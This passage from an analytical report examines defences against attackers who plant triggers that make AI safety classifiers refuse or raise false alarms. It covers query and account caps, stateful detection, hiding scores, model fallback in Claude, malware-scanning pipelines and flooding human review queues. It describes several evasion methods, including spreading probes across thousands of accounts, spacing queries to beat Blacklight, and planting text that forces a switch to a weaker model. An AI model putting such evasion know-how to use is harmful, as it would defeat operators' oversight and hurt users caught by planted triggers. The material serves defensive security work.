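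For images, a second guard model with a different vision encoder can be a strong defence if the service blocks a picture only when both models flag it. Photographs altered to trigger Llama Guard 3 Vision did so 82.8% of the time but triggered LLaVA-Guard only 0.9% of the time, so both would flag at most 0.9% of them. Requiring both models to flag a picture also lowers the detection rate. If each model caught 90% of dangerous pictures and their misses were independent, the service would block only 81%. An attacker with copies of both models could also try to alter a picture to trigger both at once, which the researchers didn't test.

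Blocking when either model raises an alarm catches more real danger, but it also lets the attacker target whichever model is easier to trigger.

For planted documents, a second language model helps much less. Suppose two models each refuse 66% of attacked questions, about TabooRAG's average without screening, and the system answers unless both refuse. If their failures were independent, both would refuse 44% of the time. With the average agreement that Li and colleagues measured, the figure is about 49%. Shared failures add about five percentage points, but the larger problem is that each model is so easy to block on its own. The system would also answer requests that really are dangerous whenever the more permissive model accepted them.

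Giving the checks different inputs would probably help more. A planted document can't trigger a classifier that sees only the user's question. If that classifier labels the question harmless and the main model refuses only after reading the retrieved documents, the documents caused the refusal. The system could then retry the question, leaving out a different document each time. If the model stops refusing when a particular document is left out, that document is worth inspecting.

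With five documents, this means up to five extra answers for each suspicious refusal. It would also flag a real court order, because a real restriction changes the answer in the same way as an invented one, so someone would still have to check whether the order exists.

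## Limiting queries, accounts and feedback

An attacker looking for a trigger on a live service has to send messages, usually from several accounts, and learn from the replies. The operator can limit the number of messages and accounts and decide how much each reply reveals. These limits also affect honest users, and how much they hinder an attacker depends on how many prompts the search needs. Hackett and Garraghan needed 40 prompts to detect a separate classifier, while a black-box search like the one Zhang, Xiong and Mao ran could take about 30,000. The calculations here assume 10,000.

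### Caps on messages and alarms

If each account can send 50 messages a day, a 10,000-message search takes one account 200 days, but 200 accounts can finish it in a day. The forty-prompt test fits within one account's daily limit. A cap on messages therefore works only against long searches, and only if accounts are hard to get.

Query limits restrict the busiest honest users. A programmer who works with an AI agent may need more than 50 requests in an hour, and a company that serves all its customers through one account couldn't operate under such a limit. The operator can sell these users a higher limit, but an attacker can buy it too.

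A cap on alarms is gentler, because most honest people rarely cause one. Suppose the operator holds an account after ten alarms, which means suspending it until someone has looked at it. If half the messages in the search raise alarms, each account lasts for 20 messages and the search uses up 500 accounts. With *n* for the number of messages, *s* for the share that raise alarms and *k* for the number of alarms allowed:

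accounts used up = *n·s* / *k*

This cap hinders someone looking for a trigger more than someone trying to evade the classifier, because a trigger search raises more alarms as it succeeds. If 90% of the messages raised alarms, the search would use up 900 accounts.

The limit's effectiveness depends largely on whether the alarm count resets. If it resets every night, an attacker can stop at nine alarms, or about 18 messages, and use the same account again the next day.

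| Rule | Time with one account | Accounts needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 messages a day | 200 days | 200 |
| Hold after ten alarms in total | Cannot finish | 500, all lost |
| Hold after ten alarms in one day | 556 days | 556, none lost |

Without a reset, honest users reach the limit too. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a person who sends 50 messages a day gets a tenth false alarm after about 40 days. A daily reset solves this for most people, but some users raise many more false alarms than others. A toxicologist whose questions raise alarms 30% of the time would reach ten on the first day, after about 33 messages.

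Attackers can also use the cap to get a victim's account held. A trigger planted in a conversation can raise another alarm every time the victim tries again, so nine retries would be enough. An operator can prevent this by counting repeated alarms from the same content only once. Alarms caused by a retrieved document need a separate count, since the user didn't write the document. That count still needs some limit, or attackers would put their probing messages into documents.

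### How cheaply accounts multiply

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an idea of how many accounts a determined group can get. In February, the company accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using Claude's answers to train their own models (distillation). It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time, over 40 times the number needed for the 500-account search, and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

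These companies were well funded and wanted something far more valuable than a trigger. The figures also don't include the price of an account. A business trying to disrupt a competitor could perhaps rent access from the same resellers, but a student with a grudge probably wouldn't, so caps are still useful against amateurs.

A daily cap on messages per account would have constrained one later campaign but not another. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. With a cap of 50 messages per account, that peak would have required about 60,000 accounts. But *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites another campaign, from Anthropic's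 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged only about six requests a day, far below the cap, yet at that rate the accounts together could send 10,000 probing messages in eight hours.

Anthropic traced the February accounts partly through network addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. An operator who can link accounts like this can apply one cap to the whole group. This risks capping legitimate users together, because many people at a university or an office share one network address and sometimes one payment card.

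### Identity, payment and trusted access

The price of queries hardly matters. Commercial image classifiers charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries in 2023, so a search of 10,000 queries would cost no more than $15. If opening an account cost $5, the 500 accounts would cost $2,500. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to make users log in, and says that requiring a credit card or an identity card reduces risk further. Either requirement also keeps out honest people who have no card or don't want to hand over their details.

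Anthropic now asks some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie before they can use certain capabilities, according to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says that it doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs or student cards, and that an outside company, Persona, holds the images. This makes 500 accounts much harder to get, because each needs a different face and document. But ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that privacy advocates are concerned about AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of people. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many users will have to verify their identity. If an operator demands identification after an alarm, anyone who can trigger an alarm on another person's account can cause that person to be asked for ID.

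Trusted access helps people like the toxicologist. The operator checks who they are and what they work on, then gives them a higher limit or a less restrictive classifier. OpenAI's *Safety checks* mentions such a programme for the life sciences. Researchers at a known institution can usually prove their purpose, but independent researchers and hobbyists may find that difficult.

Attackers also apply for trusted accounts. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often set up accounts through its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three. An attacker can easily hide a search in a trusted account, because the operator expects alarming messages from it. But if trusted users get a different classifier, what the attacker learns about it may not apply to the public one.

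### Telling one end user from a whole application

Many people reach a language model through another company's application, so the model's provider may see only one account for thousands of people. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. A competitor could therefore try to sabotage an application by signing up as an ordinary customer and repeatedly sending text that raises alarms.

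OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a code that the application sends with each request and that stays the same for each end user. Developers can create it by scrambling the user's email address, so OpenAI doesn't learn who the person is. OpenAI can then delay that user's answers during extra checks or, after a high-confidence violation, block the identifier without affecting other customers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes such codes to Anthropic and Meta as well.

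An application that serves strangers should use identifiers, even though OpenAI doesn't require them. OpenAI warns that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. It also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which is difficult when accounts are easy to get. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send only a code for the current session, so a returning visitor may look like a new person.

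OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an identifier. If OpenAI mistook a planted trigger for a serious violation by the person who uploaded it, that person would have no obvious way to regain access. Until that changes, developers should keep enough records to show where the content came from.

### Detecting many similar messages

Someone testing whether small changes help has to send many nearly identical messages. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for this pattern instead of judging each input alone. Their system, built for images, kept a history for each account and banned the account when a new image was too similar to earlier ones. Spreading the messages across several accounts defeats this defense. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, completed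 six kinds of attack using 2 to 21 accounts each.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each image with earlier ones from every account. It rounds off the pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a short code from which nobody can reconstruct the original. It keeps some of these codes as the image's fingerprint. If too much of the fingerprint matches an earlier image's, Blacklight rejects the new image. It detected most attacks after two to six images, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed.

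Feng and colleagues exploited a defence's rejections to learn how different two images had to be to be accepted, then spaced their images just far enough apart. For every combination of defence and image collection in their main tests, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, whereas the best earlier defence had held success close to zero. The extra queries cost from under $1 to about $18.

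A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, that increase would add 7,000 false alarms daily. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how much such systems can detect at a given false positive rate. Honest users also send queries that resemble one another, such as stills from a security camera (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, 2026).

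Blacklight still stops attackers who haven't adapted to it. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight detected the competing attacks 95 to 100% of the time, although the paper's new attack evaded it.

All these studies concern misclassified images, and there is less evidence on text. In a small test by Feng and colleagues, Blacklight cut the success rate of a synonym-swapping attack from 100% to 0%. An adapted version of the attack reached 78%, but had to change a fifth of the words on average. An attacker could disguise the search by Zhang, Xiong and Mao by using new questions in each round, but it would then be harder to tell whether the trigger or the question had changed the result.

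Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built a program that detects attempts to extract the hidden instructions of a language model application. It links each message to the most similar earlier one, and a small neural network classifies the resulting pattern as an attack or as an ordinary conversation in which someone keeps rephrasing a request. The program detected 91 to 100% of attack messages, with a false positive rate of up to 3.4%. At its highest, that rate is nearly seven times that of the warning classifier in the earlier example, so the program is better suited to choosing accounts to review than to blocking messages. The study excludes attackers who work together across accounts.

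Khilar studied that case, using real chatbot conversations and simulated distillation campaigns. Each campaign used 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 messages a week. Monitors that checked accounts one by one caught almost nothing. Monitors that searched for groups of accounts with an unusual shared pattern caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. When the attacker filled half of each account's traffic with ordinary messages, the best monitor still caught the campaign in 50 to 96% of weeks.

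In these tests, the attacker controlled 14 to 50% of the monitored accounts, which made the campaigns easier to detect. Khilar found no usable detector when the attacker's share was 2.5% or less. The 500 accounts in the earlier example would make up 0.5% of a service with 100,000 active accounts. The monitors also flagged simulated honest customers who tested a model from several accounts about as often as they flagged attack campaigns. The best monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 32% when the attacker started slowly during the weeks from which the monitor learned what was normal.

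The method did better when Khilar supplied some of the guilty accounts. Starting from 30% of them, it found 96 to 100% of the whole group, although with settings that a real operator couldn't know in advance. An operator who has already linked a few accounts through a payment card could look for the rest by searching for similar messages. It would make sense to do this quietly and act against the whole group at once, since Feng and colleagues' attacks adapted in response to the rejection of individual messages.

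### How much the reply reveals

An exact score is the most useful reply an attacker can get. Suppose the classifier raises an alarm at 0.5 and a small change moves a message from 0.31 to 0.34. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped. If the classifier reported only whether it had raised an alarm, the attacker would see no difference until a message crossed the threshold.

Feng and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much hiding scores helps. Against Blacklight, on one collection of large photographs, an attack that used scores always succeeded and took about 10,600 queries. A comparable attack that used only the final label succeeded half the time and took about 27,600. At 50 queries a day, the first attack would take 211 days and the second 552. On very small images, the two attacks needed about the same number of queries, so hiding scores doesn't always help.

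Developers need scores to set their own thresholds, but they don't have to show those scores to users. Withholding them doesn't keep them secret if the application relies on OpenAI's moderation model, because the model is free for developers and an attacker can query it directly.

A provider could also return altered scores. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) examined an earlier method that made an attacker's progress look like a setback without changing the final label. Under attack, a classifier protected this way got 61.7% of images right, but only 41.5% when the attacker reversed direction after getting stuck. Their own method, which switches between truthful and misleading changes over very short intervals, withstood attacks better. It does nothing against attackers who use only the label, and it gives honest developers slightly wrong scores.

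The category name reveals less than a score, but an attacker can use it to work out which subject to stay with. It is also what an honest user most needs to rephrase a question. A bare refusal hides the category, but the attacker still learns that the classifier flagged the request. To hide whether the classifier or the language model refused, the operator has to use the same wording and technical codes for both and keep their response times similar.

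Delays achieve little by themselves. Adding ten seconds to every reply would lengthen a search of 10,000 messages by about 28 hours on one account, but by only about eight minutes if it were split across 200 accounts. It would also make honest users wait. Delaying only suspicious messages spares most of them, but then the attacker can tell from the delay that a message triggered a classifier.

Random replies are worse. If the service reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, an attacker could send each message five times and take the majority verdict, which would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The search would then take 50,000 messages instead of 10,000. Meanwhile, a service with a million messages a day would block about 100,000 harmless ones, far more false alarms than most attackers could cause, and let through a tenth of the dangerous messages it would otherwise have caught.

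### Explaining a block to the person it affects

Every explanation also reaches attackers, which is the argument for saying little. In the experiment by Man, Shang and colleagues, giving no explanation lowered the attackers' success rate by nine percentage points, but most of the problem remained.

Victims of deliberately triggered warnings suffer badly when a system doesn't explain its blocks, because they can't fix a problem they don't know about. An employee whose chatbot stops during every reply to one support ticket may try for an hour before suspecting the customer's message. If a notice identified the attached ticket as the cause, the employee could remove the ticket at once. The person who planted the trigger wouldn't normally see that notice, unless they were testing the trigger on their own account.

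Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires some services to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they impose restrictions because a user's content is illegal or breaks their terms (quoted from Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). These restrictions include removing or demoting content and suspending an account. The statement must give the facts behind the decision and the rule the provider relied on, say whether the provider used automated means, and explain how the user can contest the decision. It doesn't have to include a score or a threshold. The requirement doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content sent in bulk.

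Article 17 applies to hosting services, such as social networks and video platforms, which store information that users provide. A platform that removed a protest video because of a song in the background would have to explain the removal. The article fits a chatbot that declines to answer a question less well, because the refusal doesn't restrict anything the user published. The chatbot's provider may still have duties over files or shared conversations that it stores. A company that scans incoming files for its own security team isn't providing a hosting service.

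Even where no law requires a notice, a reasonable one would state the broad rule, identify the file or message that caused the alarm and offer a way to object. It would leave out the score, the exact words and the name of the classifier. Such a notice helps an attacker a little, but it gives an honest person enough information to respond.

### Attackers who practise elsewhere and innocent senders

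These limits do not affect searches on a surrogate, which is how Li, Wang and colleagues prepared documents that blocked most questions on GPT-5.2. Strict limits may encourage attackers to use surrogates. Keeping the classifier's name private makes a good surrogate harder to choose, which helps most against triggers that transfer poorly, such as altered photographs.

The limits also fail when innocent people set off the classifier. If 1,000 people download an altered photograph and upload it to the same service, each account raises one alarm. No account comes near a cap, and every owner could pass an identity check. Comparing fingerprints across accounts would reveal that the alarms all involve the same picture, but rejecting every later copy, as Blacklight does, would block innocent users, as the attacker intended. The operator should instead inspect the photograph and leave the accounts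 alone. For documents that a RAG system retrieves, the comparison has to include the documents, because the users' questions may have nothing in common.

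## Deciding what an alarm may do

Limits on messages and accounts can't help once a trigger has reached an innocent person. The damage then depends on what the operator lets an alarm do. Few people would bother to set off an alarm that only adds a line to a log, but someone with a grudge might work hard to set off one that suspends an account.

Let *b* be the harm that the operator prevents by acting on a real alarm, and *c* the harm that the operator does by acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile on average when:

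precision > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a service blocks flagged messages, and a wrongful block does a ninth as much harm as a rightful block prevents. Blocking then does more good than harm only if precision exceeds 10%. In the earlier example of a service with a million messages a day, precision is 16% on an ordinary day, so blocking is worthwhile. Provoking 5,000 alarms lowers precision to 8.7%, and blocking then does more harm than good. A milder response, whose wrongful use did a hundredth as much harm as its rightful use prevented, would need a precision of only about 1%, so it would still be worthwhile during the attack.

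This calculation assumes that every provoked alarm harms somebody. That is true when victims unknowingly submit the trigger, but an attacker who sends it from their own account blocks only themselves.

An operator can reduce ordinary false alarms by reserving severe responses for messages with very high scores. This does little against a planted request for weapons instructions, because the classifier is right to give such a request a high score. Before responding severely, the operator needs evidence from outside the text, above all about who wrote it.

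### From a log entry to a suspended account

Logging a false alarm does almost no harm. If the alarm is real, the dangerous answer still goes out, and the log only helps someone investigate afterwards. Logging alone suits a new classifier whose false positive rate the operator doesn't know yet. Someone probing the classifier also learns nothing from it.

A warning that the user can dismiss interrupts them briefly and reduces their trust in the next warning. It can protect people who want to avoid the danger, such as an employee about to open a malicious attachment, but it won't stop someone looking for forbidden help.

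Blocking one message stops a dangerous answer, although the sender can rephrase it and try again. If the block is a false alarm, the user loses one answer, and the loss stays small if they can find and remove the cause. Ending the whole conversation works better against someone who pursues a forbidden goal in small steps, but it also lets a planted trigger destroy hours of work. Anthropic's sample code for handling refusals clears the whole history, but an application that reads strangers' documents would do better to remove only the passage that triggered the refusal.

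Switching to a weaker model lets the work continue at a lower quality. If the request really is dangerous, the switch helps only if the weaker model can't do much harm by answering it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the response therefore varies by subject and by model. Opus 5.5 hands over certain biology requests to Opus 5, which answers them itself because Anthropic considers it less capable of risky research. Both models completely block attempts to extract their private reasoning.

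Notifying someone outside the company can save a life, but a false notification can bring the police to a teenager's door, and a later correction can't undo that. A reviewer should see the conversation and the source of the flagged text before the company notifies anyone. But the law may require the company to act. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) obliges hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of something that makes them suspect a crime threatening a person's life or safety. A reviewer who finds that the alarming sentence came from a downloaded web page may not suspect a crime.

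Suspending an account takes away everything the person does with the service. The service can already block each dangerous message the classifier detects, so suspension helps only by stopping those it would miss. With a detection rate of 95%, someone who sends 100 dangerous messages gets about five through. If the operator suspends the account at the third alarm, the average falls to 0.16. This greatly reduces what a persistent attacker gets through, but it has no benefit if the three alarms came from a document that somebody else planted.

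Some services take milder measures against a whole account. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming tool Codex sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. After repeated flags, it could send all of the account's requests there until the user resolved the flags through a trusted-access programme or the measure expired. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI applies temporary extra checks that can cover both ChatGPT and Codex, and new risky activity can extend them. If text in a fetched file counts as the user's activity, a trigger in a code library that a programmer's agent reads every day could keep the checks in place indefinitely. This is an inference from the rules, not a reported case.

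### How an interface reports a refusal

An application must detect an alarm before it can respond sensibly. In September 2025, Anthropic gave developers no reason when a classifier stopped an answer. Refusals from newer Claude models usually include one of five categories: cyberattacks, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, and other harms. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* acknowledges that harmless work can trigger most of them. The category can be blank, so an application should check for the refusal rather than the category.

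The refusal arrives with an HTTP success code, just as a normal answer does, so software that watches only for errors will miss it. In a batch of requests, a refused item is also labeled "succeeded". Anthropic recommends logging every refusal and every answer from a fallback model (one that takes over after a refusal), and raising an alert when the two counts diverge.

When the model itself refuses, it does so in ordinary text with no special code. An answer can also end early for reasons unrelated to safety. The first two columns below follow Anthropic's descriptions, mainly in *Stop reasons and fallback*. The third is a suggestion for a program that scans files for malware.

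| What the scanner receives | What happened | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A finished answer with a verdict on the file | Claude completed the task | The verdict |
| A finished answer that declines the task | The model itself refused | Not examined |
| A refusal code, perhaps with part of an answer | A classifier stopped the request | Not examined; discard the partial answer |
| An answer that breaks off at a length limit | Claude ran out of room | Not fully examined |
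| An empty answer with the normal code for completion | Claude ended its turn without writing anything | Not examined |
| An error code | The service was overloaded or faulty | Not examined; try again later |

Only the first row gives any evidence that a file is clean. ESET's package with the endlessly repeated flattery would probably fall in the fourth row.

A refusal can also cost the victim money. Anthropic charges for some refusals that come before any output, including those in the biology category, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments AI companies bill by), each refusal triggered by a biology passage planted in a 20,000-token file would cost the victim 20 cents.

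### Switching Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, along with suspected distillation attempts. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better for users than a refusal, and reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus.

A user can cause a switch from Fable 5 to Opus without writing anything alarming. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, in which case the same content may cause another switch. Developers who build on Claude have to turn on automatic switching themselves.

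In *A PDF Picked My Model*, Kaplan (2026) tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Kaplan asked Fable to summarise a harmless one-page handout on undergraduate biology, but Opus wrote the summary instead. The same text on a web page had the same effect. When asking about the handout, Kaplan told the model not to go into laboratory procedures, which may have contributed to the alarm. Kaplan ran the test before Anthropic's August update made such switches rarer, so the handout might not cause one today. Kaplan's company, Origin, sells software that records such switches.

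Kaplan infers two ways to exploit the switch. An attacker could plant biology text in a document to send a difficult job to a model more likely to get it wrong. The attacker could also add a hidden instruction that Fable would ignore but Opus 4.8 would follow. Kaplan demonstrates the switch but neither attack, and gives no example of such an instruction.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, provides some evidence of the loss of quality. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable handled alone and 17.6% of those on which Opus took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. According to the article, Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done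 the work.

Two features for developers could make a planted trigger more damaging, though this is also an inference. First, after a switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This spares the developer repeated refusals but also prolongs the trigger's effect. Second, the user gets a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit. Someone might use up that limit by causing enough switches in a company's traffic.

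An operator should record which model gave each answer, since the response includes the model's name. For work that needs the stronger model, turning off automatic switching in Anthropic's apps may be better, because a flagged conversation then pauses and a person can look for the cause. If switching stays on, the application should check again before letting the weaker model take risky actions.

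Anthropic initially hid Fable's safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison reproduced, it explained that visible safeguards "can be probed" and so take time to make robust. It soon made these safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden safeguard can be worse than an open refusal for the victim of a planted trigger, because the victim has no reason to look for a cause.

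### One poisoned file in two pipelines

Suppose a company has an AI tool check software packages before its programmers install them. One package contains 40 files, and the 17th contains malware and a comment asking for help with a weapon, as in Hades and GuardBreaker.

A weak pipeline joins all 40 files and the analyst's question into one prompt. When a classifier stops the request, the pipeline receives a success code, searches the empty answer for the word "malicious", doesn't find it and marks the package as clean. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a similar failure with Anthropic's old test string. If the model's answer determines which tools run next, none of them run after a refusal, and the record can look as if the pipeline finished normally.

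A sound pipeline records where every passage came from and sends the 40 files one at a time, so one refusal can't block the results for the other 39. A classifier judges the analyst's question separately and finds it harmless. If the request with the 17th file is refused, the file is therefore the likely cause, and the analyst's account isn't flagged. The pipeline records the file as "not examined" and blocks the package from being installed.

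Next, it looks for the offending passage. An ordinary search of the comments would find this one. If that failed, the pipeline could split the file in half, submit both halves, and repeat with whichever half caused a refusal. In a file of 1,000 lines, ten rounds would narrow the cause to one line, if a single line is enough to cause the refusal. But each round raises another alarm on the company's account. A company that does this often should arrange trusted access first or run the search on its own classifier.

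The pipeline then removes the passage and resubmits the rest of the file to the model. Even if the model finds nothing wrong with the rest, the file can't be treated as clean yet, because an attacker could have mixed working malware into the removed passage. A person, or a tool that doesn't interpret text as requests, still has to check that passage. If the model refuses again, the whole file needs the same check.

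Judging the user's request separately can let users evade the classifier. Someone who wants weapons instructions could write the question in a file and ask the chatbot to answer whatever the file contains. That user has adopted the file's request, so the service should treat it as the user's own. Checking the model's answer also helps, because instructions for building a weapon are dangerous wherever the question came from, while a report that a file contains a weapons request is harmless.

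This procedure works less well against documents like TabooRAG's, which contain no obviously forbidden passage for the pipeline to remove and usually get past a second check on the refusal.

### When a check cannot finish

The sound pipeline fails closed, since it holds the package until some check finishes. Failing closed makes most sense before an action that nobody can undo. An infected package can steal passwords as soon as a programmer installs it, while a day's delay usually does little harm. OpenAI similarly tells developers whose AI agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to pause ambiguous actions for human approval and to "fail closed when review is unavailable".

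Failing open makes the most sense when delay does serious harm and other protection remains. If the classifier on a chatbot for teenagers crashes, failing closed leaves every user without an answer, including someone who needs help that night. If the chatbot fails open, the model can still refuse dangerous requests, and the operator can show a crisis line number to everyone until the classifier works again. Failing closed would also let anyone who can crash the classifier shut down the service.

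The right choice also depends on who is planting triggers. Suppose a public software library receives 100,000 releases a day, and its AI scanner can't finish checking 200 of them, two of which contain malware. Failing open publishes the two malicious releases, and failing closed delays the 198 innocent ones. If malware authors start planting forbidden text routinely, more of the unchecked releases will contain malware, and failing closed looks better. But if someone slips forbidden text into 5,000 innocent projects to obstruct them, failing closed delays them all.

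The library can limit both kinds of damage by holding each unfinished release for a fixed time, such as a day, while other tools examine it. During that time, it can also let people read the code but not install it.

### Telling an attacker from a victim

Before punishing anyone, an operator should find out whether the user typed the flagged text, pasted it, uploaded it in a file or received it from a web page. Text from a web page is weak evidence against the user. Typed text is stronger, but someone else may have typed it at an unlocked laptop. An unfamiliar device, or a sudden change of subject lasting a few minutes, would be a reason to ask the account's owner first.

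The pattern of repeated attempts also helps distinguish a victim from someone searching for a trigger. A victim who doesn't know what is wrong tends to reword the question and resend the same document, with the trigger still in it, while someone searching for a trigger changes the trigger and often keeps the question. This isn't conclusive, because an honest user may edit a document to get it past the filter, and an attacker may send a finished trigger repeatedly.

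A long history with few alarms counts in a user's favour, and Anthropic says it considers an account's trust signals. But attackers can take over old accounts, and honest newcomers have no history. When the evidence is unclear, the operator can remove the content and leave the account alone. If the behaviour continues, the operator should escalate from a warning to a temporary suspension, and then to a permanent one.

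Some victims will still lose their accounts, so they need a way to appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. For the previous six months, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but there was only one appeal for every 28 bans, so the number of reversals is a poor measure of how many bans were wrong. The bans also had many causes besides alarms. If people appealed at the same rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have received about 400,000 appeals.

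Anthropic says a user has to log in to the banned account to reach its appeal form. Someone whose account an attacker has taken over may be unable to log in.

European law gives users of social networks and other online platforms firmer rights. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, a platform must accept complaints about a decision free of charge for at least six months after making it, and it can't leave the outcome of a complaint to automated systems alone.

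If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, Article 23 requires the platform to warn them and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. The platform must also warn and then temporarily suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. In both cases, it must consider at least the number of abusive items, their share of everything the person submitted, how serious the abuse and its consequences are, and the person's intention if the platform can identify it.

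Considering both the number and the share of groundless notices protects diligent people. If 50 notices are groundless, the error rate is 1% for a volunteer who filed 5,000 notices and about 96% for someone who filed 52. But an attacker can lower the share by adding correct notices. The rule is also weak against a crowd, because if 1,000 people each file one groundless notice against the same activist, none of them has done so frequently.

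Article 23 covers complaints from people, not alarms from classifiers. It applies only to services that distribute users' content to the public, so it probably doesn't cover a private conversation with a chatbot. It also exempts most small companies. A chatbot's operator could still apply the four tests to alarms, though the first two, the number and share of messages that raise them, can mislead. If a user sends 40 messages about one poisoned document and 30 of them raise alarms, both tests count against the user. The operator would have to check where the text came from to see that the user meant no harm.

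## Protecting human reviewers and costly second checks from floods

A flood of provoked alarms does damage even if reviewers recognize every one as provoked, because real alarms wait in the same queue. A flood can overload a slow, compute-intensive second model in the same way.

### How many provoked alarms hide a real one

The service described earlier handles a million messages a day, and its classifier raises 5,945 alarms, 950 of them real. If its staff can review 6,000 alarms a day, then on a normal day they can review every alarm and have time for 55 more.

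Now suppose someone sends 5,000 harmless messages that all raise alarms. The queue grows to 10,945 messages, and staff review 55% of them, chosen at random. The classifier still flags 950 of the 1,000 dangerous messages, but staff see only 521 of those on average.

With *C* for the number of alarms that staff can review, *A* for the normal number of alarms and *F* for the provoked ones, an overloaded team sees this share of the real alarms:

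share reviewed = *C* / (*A* + *F*)

Each extra alarm does less than the last to help an attacker hide a particular message. The first 5,000 alarms give the message a 45% chance of going unread, but a 90% chance takes about 54,000.

If reviewers take alarms in order of arrival, they eventually see every alarm, but a flood delays them all. A one-day flood leaves a backlog of 4,945 cases, so a new alarm waits about 20 hours. If staff can clear only 55 cases a day beyond the new arrivals, they need 90 days to catch up. Reviewing the highest-scoring alarms first helps if the provoked alarms score low, but an attacker can choose a trigger that scores high.

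### Grouping similar alarms

If the 5,000 messages are near-copies of 50 texts, software can group them into 50 clusters, and a reviewer can judge each cluster as one case. That brings the total down to 5,995 cases, five fewer than the staff can review.

An attacker can defeat this by varying the text, as ScareMail did, and a language model can now do so far more convincingly. The result depends on how many clusters the messages form:

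| Clusters formed by the 5,000 messages | Cases to review | Real alarms reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,995 | 950 |
| 500 | 6,445 | 884 |
| 2,500 | 8,445 | 675 |
| 5,000 | 10,945 | 521 |

Looser matching would catch more variants, but it would also group unrelated messages, including some that raised real alarms. Grouping by sender is a better second step. If 5,000 different messages come from 50 accounts, a reviewer can open each account once and read its alarms together. If innocent people pass on one trigger from many accounts, the software can group the alarms by trigger instead.

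An attacker can also hide a real case inside a cluster. Suppose 99 messages repeat a silly threat, and the hundredth adds a real name and a date. A reviewer who opens five of the hundred at random has a 5% chance of seeing the hundredth. This can also happen without an attacker, for instance when many teenagers quote the same song lyric and one of them adds a sentence about what they plan to do tonight.

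The review screen for a cluster of similar messages should show their shared text once and list every difference below it, so that a name, a date or an extra sentence stands out. Dismissing the cluster should close only the messages whose differences the reviewer has seen.

### Stick and the token bucket

Network security teams faced this problem in 2001, when Coretez Giovanni of Endeavor Systems wrote Stick, a program that floods intrusion detection systems with false alarms. In *Fun with Packets*, Giovanni describes Stick as an attack on "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Giovanni argued that organisations hire just enough people to handle a normal load of alarms, so a flood of false ones makes their planning worthless.

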